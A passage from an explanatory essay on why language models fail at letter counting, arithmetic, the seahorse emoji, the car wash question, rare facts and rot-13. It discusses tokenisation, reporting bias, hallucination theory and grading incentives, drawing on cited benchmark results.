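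Datta and colleagues also used probes on these models and could read the letter count from the early and middle layers, but a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. If these findings hold, the models had some of the information and failed to use it, much like the chess models that made illegal moves while a probe could still read the board.

*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes a model that was asked to work step by step, spelled out "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y" correctly, and then counted two r's. The tokeniser can't explain this mistake, because the model had already written out every letter.

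I therefore think the popular explanation is about half right. The tokeniser is why a model has to learn spellings, and it makes letter positions especially hard to find. But counting is a separate skill, and many of the tested models lacked it.

### Writing the letters out

If models fail because tokens hide individual letters, a chain of thought should help, because writing out "s t r a w b e r r y" puts the spelling stored in a model's weights into its context. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 are not.

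| Task (exactly right) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Mask sensitive numbers in a text | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| Encode or decode a cipher | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |

The comparison between the DeepSeek models is more useful because they share a base model, whereas GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many ways. DeepSeek-R1 broke tokens into individual characters in its reasoning, and on the keystroke tasks it used about 2,100 tokens on average, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o4-mini also did much worse on some tasks when its reasoning was more limited. Its score on restoring text with scanning errors fell from 47% to 20%.

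However, reasoning doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including several from 2026. When Qwen3.6-27B judged whether a string was a palindrome, reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% if the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, mainly because the model rejected more true palindromes.

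The hardest task in their benchmark was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words. With four examples in the prompt, the best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75% of the time, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. To find character 1,400 without a tool, a model has to keep an exact running count of characters over hundreds of tokens of different lengths.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly in November 2025, but that small changes to the question still produced errors. Gemini answered incorrectly when the prompt added an extra r to the word and a distracting remark in parentheses. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself, which would make it a poor test of whether a model can count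 letters.

Having the model write code is the simplest way around the problem. A single Python command counts the r's in "strawberry" exactly, as *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* points out, but this helps only if the model uses code when a task needs it. Small models from 2024 also often failed to write a working program. In *StringLLM*, Llama-3.1-8B used code to process random strings correctly only 21.8% of the time before fine-tuning on such tasks and 66.9% afterward.

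### Digits that don't line up

Tokenisation also complicates arithmetic, because the value of a digit depends on its place. Suppose a tokeniser puts up to three digits in a token, starting from the left, and the model has to add 12345 and 678. The first number becomes "123" and "45", and the second becomes "678". The model has to add the 5 at the end of "45" to the 8 at the end of "678", and the 3 at the end of "123" to the 6 at the start of "678".

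If the tokeniser grouped digits from the right, as people do when they write 12,345, it would split 12345 into "12" and "345" and leave "678" whole. To add the two numbers, the model could add 345 and 678 to get 1,023, keep 023 and carry 1 to the 12. The pieces would line up by place value, though the model would still have to anticipate the carry because it writes the largest digits first.

In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better at addition when commas forced the tokeniser to group the digits from the right. Hou and colleagues cite their work as evidence that tokens of several digits harm arithmetic because the model can't distinguish the digits. But the numbers with commas still had three-digit tokens, so misaligned groups were probably a large part of the problem.

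Tokenisers still split numbers very differently. When Roberts and colleagues ran ten of them on the digits of π, some packed about twice as many digits into a token as others. An arithmetic result from a model with one tokeniser may therefore not hold for a model with another.

Developers can also mark each digit's place directly. Abacus embeddings, a method from 2024, give each digit an added vector that encodes its position in the number, so the network can match digits by place. Cosma and colleagues mark the order of letters within a token in a similar way. Numbers are easier to learn from if their structure survives the conversion into vectors, and the same is true of the planetary coordinates that the orbit model received as unrelated bins.

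In 2024, several chatbots made another well-known error by claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A tokeniser that groups digits could cause this, because it splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and 11 is larger than 9 as a whole number. But the training data could also cause it on its own, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. Children also misread decimals this way. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 removes the conflict, because 90 is larger than 11 whether the digits are read as a whole number or as decimal places.

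### What a model gains by reading bytes

The most direct remedy is to remove the merges. A model that reads bytes receives "strawberry" as 115, 116, 114, 97, 119, 98, 101, 114, 114, 121, in which r is always 114. But this makes the sequence several times longer, and a transformer performs roughly the same amount of computation for every item.

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation that bytes require by grouping them inside the network. A small network processes the bytes and combines them into patches, a large transformer processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. They converted an existing model, Olmo 3 7B, rather than training one from scratch, and used less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

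| Tests | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Three earlier byte models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 75.1 | 56.0 | 47.3 to 49.3 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 | 31.2 to 36.9 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 | 15.7 to 35.8 |
| Multiple choice, science | 65.5 | 66.3 | 49.0 to 62.1 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 77.7 | 56.6 to 66.5 |
| Other questions | 70.9 | 72.4 | 41.4 to 71.3 |

Bolmo did much better than Olmo on character tasks but somewhat worse on almost everything else, especially mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training in general rather than to the switch to bytes. The small gain in code came from problems that Bolmo solved at least once in 16 attempts. On the first attempt, it solved fewer HumanEval programming problems than Olmo (40.6% against 49.0%).

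The last column is the most relevant to the strawberry question. The earlier byte models did worse on the character tests than Olmo, even though they received every letter and Olmo received none. Olmo had probably trained on far more text. Access to the letters is evidently not enough to make a model good at using them.

Bolmo also had an advantage on these tests because its training data included 75 million tokens of exercises modeled on one of them. To check how much this mattered, Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo further on the same data. Bolmo still did better, so both the bytes and the exercises seem to have helped.

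Bolmo still relies partly on its tokeniser. It learned to form patches that resemble Olmo's tokens, and it adds the vector for the longest matching token to each byte. At the y of "strawberry", it may therefore still use what Olmo learned about "berry".

A less drastic option is to keep the tokeniser but vary how the text is split. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones during training, so "berry" might appear as one token in one sentence and as "b" and "erry" in another. This gives the model more evidence about which tokens share letters, and models trained this way learned more about spelling as a result.

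### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has never included a seahorse emoji. In 2025, users discovered that many chatbots would say that one exists and then fail to produce it. Typically, the chatbot would show a tropical fish or a horse, say that this was wrong, and try again, sometimes dozens of times.

The first part of the failure is the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people also remember one, and their claims are likely to be in the training text. Even without those claims, a model that has learned that there are emojis for a dolphin, an octopus and several kinds of fish would predict one for a seahorse too.

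The second part happens at the output. In its last step, a language model compares its final activations with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest probability. Suppose these vectors had just three components, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and that the model's activations were (1, 1, 1). The scores would be:

| Possible output | Vector | Score |
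|---|---|---|
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Since the last row isn't available, the model outputs a fish or a horse. The programmer Theia Vogel found signs of this in Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. When she converted the activations of its middle layers into tokens, they gave "sea" and "horse" in the place where the emoji should come. (In practice an emoji often takes several tokens, so the model may choose it in stages.)

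Before it writes, the model can't detect that there is no seahorse emoji, because nothing in the earlier layers depends on which symbols the vocabulary contains. Once it has written a fish emoji, that token becomes part of the input, so the model can detect that it isn't a seahorse and correct itself. But the weights still encode the false information that a seahorse emoji exists, so the next attempt fails in the same way.

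Changing the tokeniser would not help a model produce a seahorse emoji. A model that writes bytes can produce any Unicode character, but Unicode has no seahorse emoji. The gap in the world model is the false belief that the emoji exists, which becomes visible when the model tries to write it. If a model believed in an animal that doesn't exist, it could describe the animal in ordinary words, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

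## Everyday facts that text leaves unsaid: the car wash question

Some gaps may come from facts that people rarely write down, unlike the false belief in a seahorse emoji, which may come from what people have written. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The question quickly spread across social media.

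In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each. The models had no other instructions and had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Only 106 of the 530 answers, or 20%, were correct. More advanced models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time, but so was the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. When 10,000 people answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others probably clicked without thinking, but only seven models scored above 71.5%.

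A model can answer correctly without accounting for the need to bring the car. In a preliminary test, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving and gave the reason that growing the food a walker burns off pollutes more than the drive. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason but chose walking every time.

### What people leave out

One possible cause is reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual or important and leave out what everyone knows. This makes frequency in text a poor guide to frequency in the world. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated this in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* (2013) by counting words in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". People breathe out as often as they breathe in, but "inhaled" was almost six times as common as "exhaled".

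These facts are rare in text because nearly everyone knows them, unlike facts that are rare because few people do. People seldom have reason to write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, while advice to walk short distances is much more common. This is a plausible explanation for the wrong answers, but the tests of the car wash question did not examine training text to confirm it.

The next-token loss hardly penalized a model for ignoring the state of the board in cumulative Connect-4, but with reporting bias, the loss can reward a distorted picture of the world. "Green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. If a model matched this text perfectly and had to choose between the two colors before "banana", it would give green a probability of 4.3/5.3, or 81%.

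But such a model need not represent most bananas as green. The phrase "Most bananas are ..." is a different context, and the word that usually follows it may well be "yellow". A good enough predictor could learn both how people talk about bananas and what color they are.

### The typical colors of objects

Early models mostly failed to make this distinction. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors. They then gave language models sentences such as "Most bananas are ..." and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the color words with the human ratings.

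Reporting bias should be worst for objects with one typical color, such as carrots, because writers have little reason to mention the color. For these objects, choosing the color that most often came before the object's name in Google Books was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the best RoBERTa model and 40.4% for the best GPT-2 model. The models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the Google Books word counts than with human judgment. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

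Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. These are the results for objects with one typical color:

| Model | Approximate parameters | Correct, no examples | Correct, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
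| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

Increasing model size removed most of this bias, at least for colors. The remaining errors may make the problem look worse than it is, because nine of the ten that Liu and colleagues examined for the largest PaLM model seemed to come from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built. It is less clear how the larger models learned the colors. The word counts cover only colors written directly before an object, and a large model might learn from a longer passage that describes carrots as orange.

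The examples also made a large difference. A model can't learn the colors of nearly 200 objects from five solved examples, so the largest PaLM model must have already learned many of the colors that it failed to give without the examples.

### Why images only partly help

Training on images might help, because pictures show what writers leave out. Paik and colleagues found some support for this. They trained small networks to read colors from each model's internal representations. The colors read from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, agreed with people's judgments better than those read from the text-only models.

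But people also write the captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captions seldom mention where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after the picture. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, contain useful information about spatial relations. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

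OpenCLIP models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on questions about spatial relations, where guessing would give 25%. On captions containing "not", they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word. Larger models and more data improved counting but not results on spatial or temporal relations. Adding translated captions from other languages did not solve the problem either, so the omissions in captions are not specific to English.

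The paper's title is too strong as a general claim. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, scored about 98% on the spatial questions, but only 65% and 46% on negation. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale rather than better captions.

Better captions seem to help. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard dataset, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned an earlier or later event. When the researchers asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. They then fine-tuned a model on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to only 50.7%.

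Models may also make the opposite mistake of relying on what is typical when the case in front of them is unusual. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models correctly identified the colors of oddly colored objects only about 30% of the time. The paper suggests that knowing an object's usual color may interfere with how models interpret the picture.

### Does the model lack the fact?

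A model could recommend walking to the car wash because it lacks the fact that the car has to be there. Or it could have that fact, but the short distance could be a strong enough cue for walking to outweigh it. Telling the model that the car has to be there should help in either case, so tests that add no new facts are better for distinguishing the two explanations.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts 20 times each on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a version of the question in which the car wash is 100 meters away.

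| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The user's car and where it is parked | 30% |
| An instruction to state the situation and the task before answering | 85% |
| Both | 95% |

(The last three prompts also told the model to act as an expert adviser, which had no effect by itself.)

The instruction to state the task contains no information about cars, so the model must already have known the fact it needed. With this instruction, the model described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 correct answers and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Stating the task can put what the model knows into the context, as spelling out a word can. Jo also asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the plain question, although this follow-up gives away much of the answer.

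The remedy was much less reliable inside a long prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 when it had only the instruction to state the task, but between 0% and 30% of the time when the same instruction was part of a long prompt from a commercial product.

### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly distance affects the answer by varying it from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that hadn't learned that the car must be at the car wash should give similar answers for both trips. If that fact determined the answer, the model would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance.

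For seven open models, they calculated

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it chose driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

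All seven models fell between the two extremes. For Qwen3-32B, the odds of walking over driving were about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and 134 to 1 for the car wash. Changing the errand cut the odds by a factor of about 33, far too little to change the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving at short distances. It got the right answer because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. It did not give the car more weight than the other models did, since changing the errand from the coffee shop to the car wash shifted its odds by a factor of only about 20.

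This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that a strong cue outweighs the fact. The coffee shop question doesn't mention a car, so part of the shift may come from a simple association between cars and driving. The models also had to answer immediately. GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten in Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason.

A wider test by Li and colleagues suggests the same thing. They wrote 19 everyday scenarios, each in three versions with a strong, medium or weak cue for the wrong choice. In one scenario, for example, the car wash was 50 meters, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. Models that simply lacked the facts might also guess better with a weaker cue, but Jo's result makes that explanation less likely for the car wash.

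### Asking for the fact directly

The most direct test is to ask about the fact without the errand. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, did this for some of the 1,145 impossible tasks in their benchmark, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task included numbers that could lead the model to calculate something. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and not going along with the task 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose and rewrote the tasks to make models fail.

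Wu and colleagues then returned to the questions that each of four models had failed and asked that model about the relevant fact without the original task. Every model answered more than 90% of these new questions correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it.

However, the retest covered only cases where the model's answer had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway, so it is hardly surprising that the model could state the fact again. These cases made up 13.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, while another 41.1% never mentioned the problem. Asking about the facts behind that larger group would have been a much better test of whether the model lacked any of them.

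Models more likely fail the car wash question because they override a fact they know than because they lack it, mainly since they can produce the fact without learning anything new. They may lack some of the facts needed for the harder impossible tasks.

### When driving is the wrong answer

A model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right. To detect such models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that is light enough to carry, reverses the sensible choice. They tested ten models and measured how often each chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it was not.

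| | Chosen when necessary | Chosen when unnecessary | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on an ordinary test of hidden requirements, but it also applied those requirements in 18% of cases where they did not exist.

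The models still had particular trouble when something had to be at the destination, as the car does in the car wash question. They chose the necessary option 73% of the time on average in these scenarios, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time. When the errand was to have new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, the models chose to drive 46% of the time on average.

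Asking models to list the necessary conditions first did not solve the problem. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, this raised the share GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, it barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the requirement applied, and made the model about five percentage points more likely to choose the demanding option unnecessarily. Jo's prompt may have worked so much better because Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero, whereas the models in this experiment already met most of the requirements. Jo also had no version of the question in which walking was correct.

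None of these tests covers models released after the middle of 2026. Newer models may have seen the car wash question and its answer in their training text, so answering "drive" is no longer good evidence that a model accounts for the car needing to be there. A better test is to ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. A model that has only memorized the famous answer would still recommend driving, much as models can repeat the standard solution to a textbook problem after someone has altered it.

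## Rare facts and unusual versions of familiar tasks

Reporting bias makes some facts rare in text because people seldom state what everyone knows. Many other facts are rare because hardly anyone writes about their subject, such as the birthday of a minor official. Tasks also vary in how often they appear. The web has far more examples of alphabetical order than of reverse alphabetical order, although a person who can sort one way can sort the other. Next-token training gives a model more practice with whatever appears often, so frequency should affect both what the model knows and what it can do.

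### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested this for facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They searched the training data of several open models and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the models' accuracy on two large sets of trivia questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

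The document counts are rough. In a check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, but people given the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The best evidence that frequency matters comes from an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then retrained it without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

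Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. The larger figure is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so it shows little more than that the model would have to be impractically large. Putting a paragraph containing the answer in the prompt worked much better, and models then did no worse on rare facts than on common ones.

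The link between a fact's frequency and how well models recall it has held up. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall in OLMo, an open model, from early in its training. According to *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy is also higher when the question uses a more common form of a name.

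Knowledge of rare facts also depends on model size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gave 201 models about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did not clearly outperform older ones of the same size, whereas small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. At the most obscure level, the best models scored only 22% to 28%.

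Li's method builds some of this relationship into the test. Li used six models of increasing size to set the level of each question, and dropped questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. But most of the 201 models were not used in this selection, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them reversed.

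GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without a chain of thought, however, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with a chain of thought | 95.9% | 83.4% |

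For this model, rarity mainly affects recall, and thinking closes nearly half of the gap. The facts didn't require several steps of inference, so the chain of thought probably helped the model recall facts it had already stored. This changes how to interpret Kandpal's curve for the strongest models, since low accuracy on a rare fact may not mean that the model never learned it.

English Wikipedia is a favorable case, though. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan et al., 2026) tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. Each question was asked eight times, and a fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts from the most popular pages, the unknown share was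 at least 58% for every model. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew in Arabic from 6.5% to only 9.0%.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models lack these facts, mainly because the right answer rarely appeared in any of the eight attempts. But Calderon and colleagues uncovered stored facts by giving models the original passages, which Aijaz and colleagues didn't do, so some of these facts may be in the weights. The small benefit from thinking suggests that most are not, at least in models of this size.

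A model may also remember only part of what people have written about a fact. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions to which sources give two different answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52.4% of the time, and gave neither answer or an incorrect one only 2.4% of the time. Models were more likely to give both when the less common answer had more support in web documents. The test measures knowledge of what sources claim, so leaving out the second date isn't necessarily a gap in a model's world model, because Mother Teresa was born on only one of the two dates.

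### Why a well-trained model invents birthdays

When a language model hasn't learned a fact, it often gives a plausible false answer instead of "I don't know". Researchers call this a hallucination. In 2025, the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining should produce such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

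Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays. Eight give Einstein's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different people. The singleton rate is the share of statements that give a birthday found nowhere else in the data, so here it is 2/10, or 20%.

The model may well memorize those two birthdays, but they help estimate how many birthdays are missing. If someone hides one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the person in it doesn't appear in the other nine. A new question from the same source is much like the hidden statement, so about 20% of new questions should be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. (This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and ten statements are far too few for it to be reliable.) A guess about one of those people is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the overall error rate is 19.9%.

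The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20%, δ = 0 and 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%. With one million statements, it is less than 8%, so the familiar "at least 20%" applies only to very large sets of training statements.

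The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, but a model might guess someone's nationality from one and do better than the bound.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training text. A user who asks only about obscure people will see more errors than this, and one who asks only about Einstein will see fewer.
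- Each question has one correct answer, written in one way, and the training statements are all true. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this is not so.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that it gives confident answers about as often as the training text contains them.

Calibration is a natural result of training. If the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above 1/E differs from their total probability in the text, multiplying those probabilities by a single factor and rescaling the rest would reduce the next-token loss. Training therefore tends to remove this difference, δ.

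### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

The next comparison is between two models that have both memorized every birthday in the training text. That text always answers questions about birthdays, and 20% of new questions are about people who do not appear in it.

| | Response about unseen people | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Every date equally likely | 19.9% | 0 |
| Abstainer | "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 |

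The second model is confident in all its responses, but they match the text only 80% of the time. Its δ is therefore 0.2, and subtracting this from the singleton rate reduces the bound to zero, so hallucination is not inevitable. The bound applies to a model that imitates its training text faithfully, and text seldom includes people saying that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

The next-token loss penalizes abstaining. If each date is one token, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9, on a birthday it hasn't seen in training. The loss rises to 10.5 if the model gives 99% of its probability to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates.

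Tests support the theory's general direction but not its exact predictions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that effect sizes varied considerably between models and datasets. The theory also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), notes that few article titles are likely to be missing from the training data, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references.

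### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers could teach models to abstain in the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade each answer as either right or wrong, and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

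They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but at 60% confidence the expected score falls to −0.6 and it should abstain.

Training experiments are consistent with this explanation. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers made models stop abstaining, while a reward that accounts for what the model knows reduced hallucinations in Llama 3.1 by 38.6% on one question set and slightly improved its accuracy. Simply adding a reward for abstention worked less well, because models learned to abstain too often.

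Models with equal knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained more often, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Abstention can also vary with the language of the question. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 expressed doubt about 51.5% of unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English.

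At least some models have the information they need to abstain. In three of the models that Aijaz and colleagues tested, a linear probe could tell known facts from unknown ones before the model wrote anything. Given one random fact of each kind, the probe ranked the known one higher 89% to 95% of the time. The models' answers often don't reflect this information.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on the current version, with 79%, and two Gemini 4 models as having the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis list, the highest accuracy was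 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, although the questions may have changed between versions.

The small model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of only 8% on the current list, so a model can abstain appropriately without storing many facts. But a model can also get a low rate by declining too many questions. GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

### A cipher with an unlikely answer

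Frequency also affects tasks that require no facts about the world. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with a single correct answer that a simple procedure can find. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "come" becomes "pbzr" and "code" becomes "pbqr". A person who knows the procedure can decode any sentence, whether or not it makes sense.

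GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task for GPT-4 | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Form a word from initial letters | 76% | 67% |

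The tokeniser is unlikely to explain this. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of single-token words, and when McCoy and colleagues replaced words to make sentences less likely, they chose replacements with the same number of tokens.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

p(answer | cipher text) ∝ p(cipher text | answer) · p(answer)

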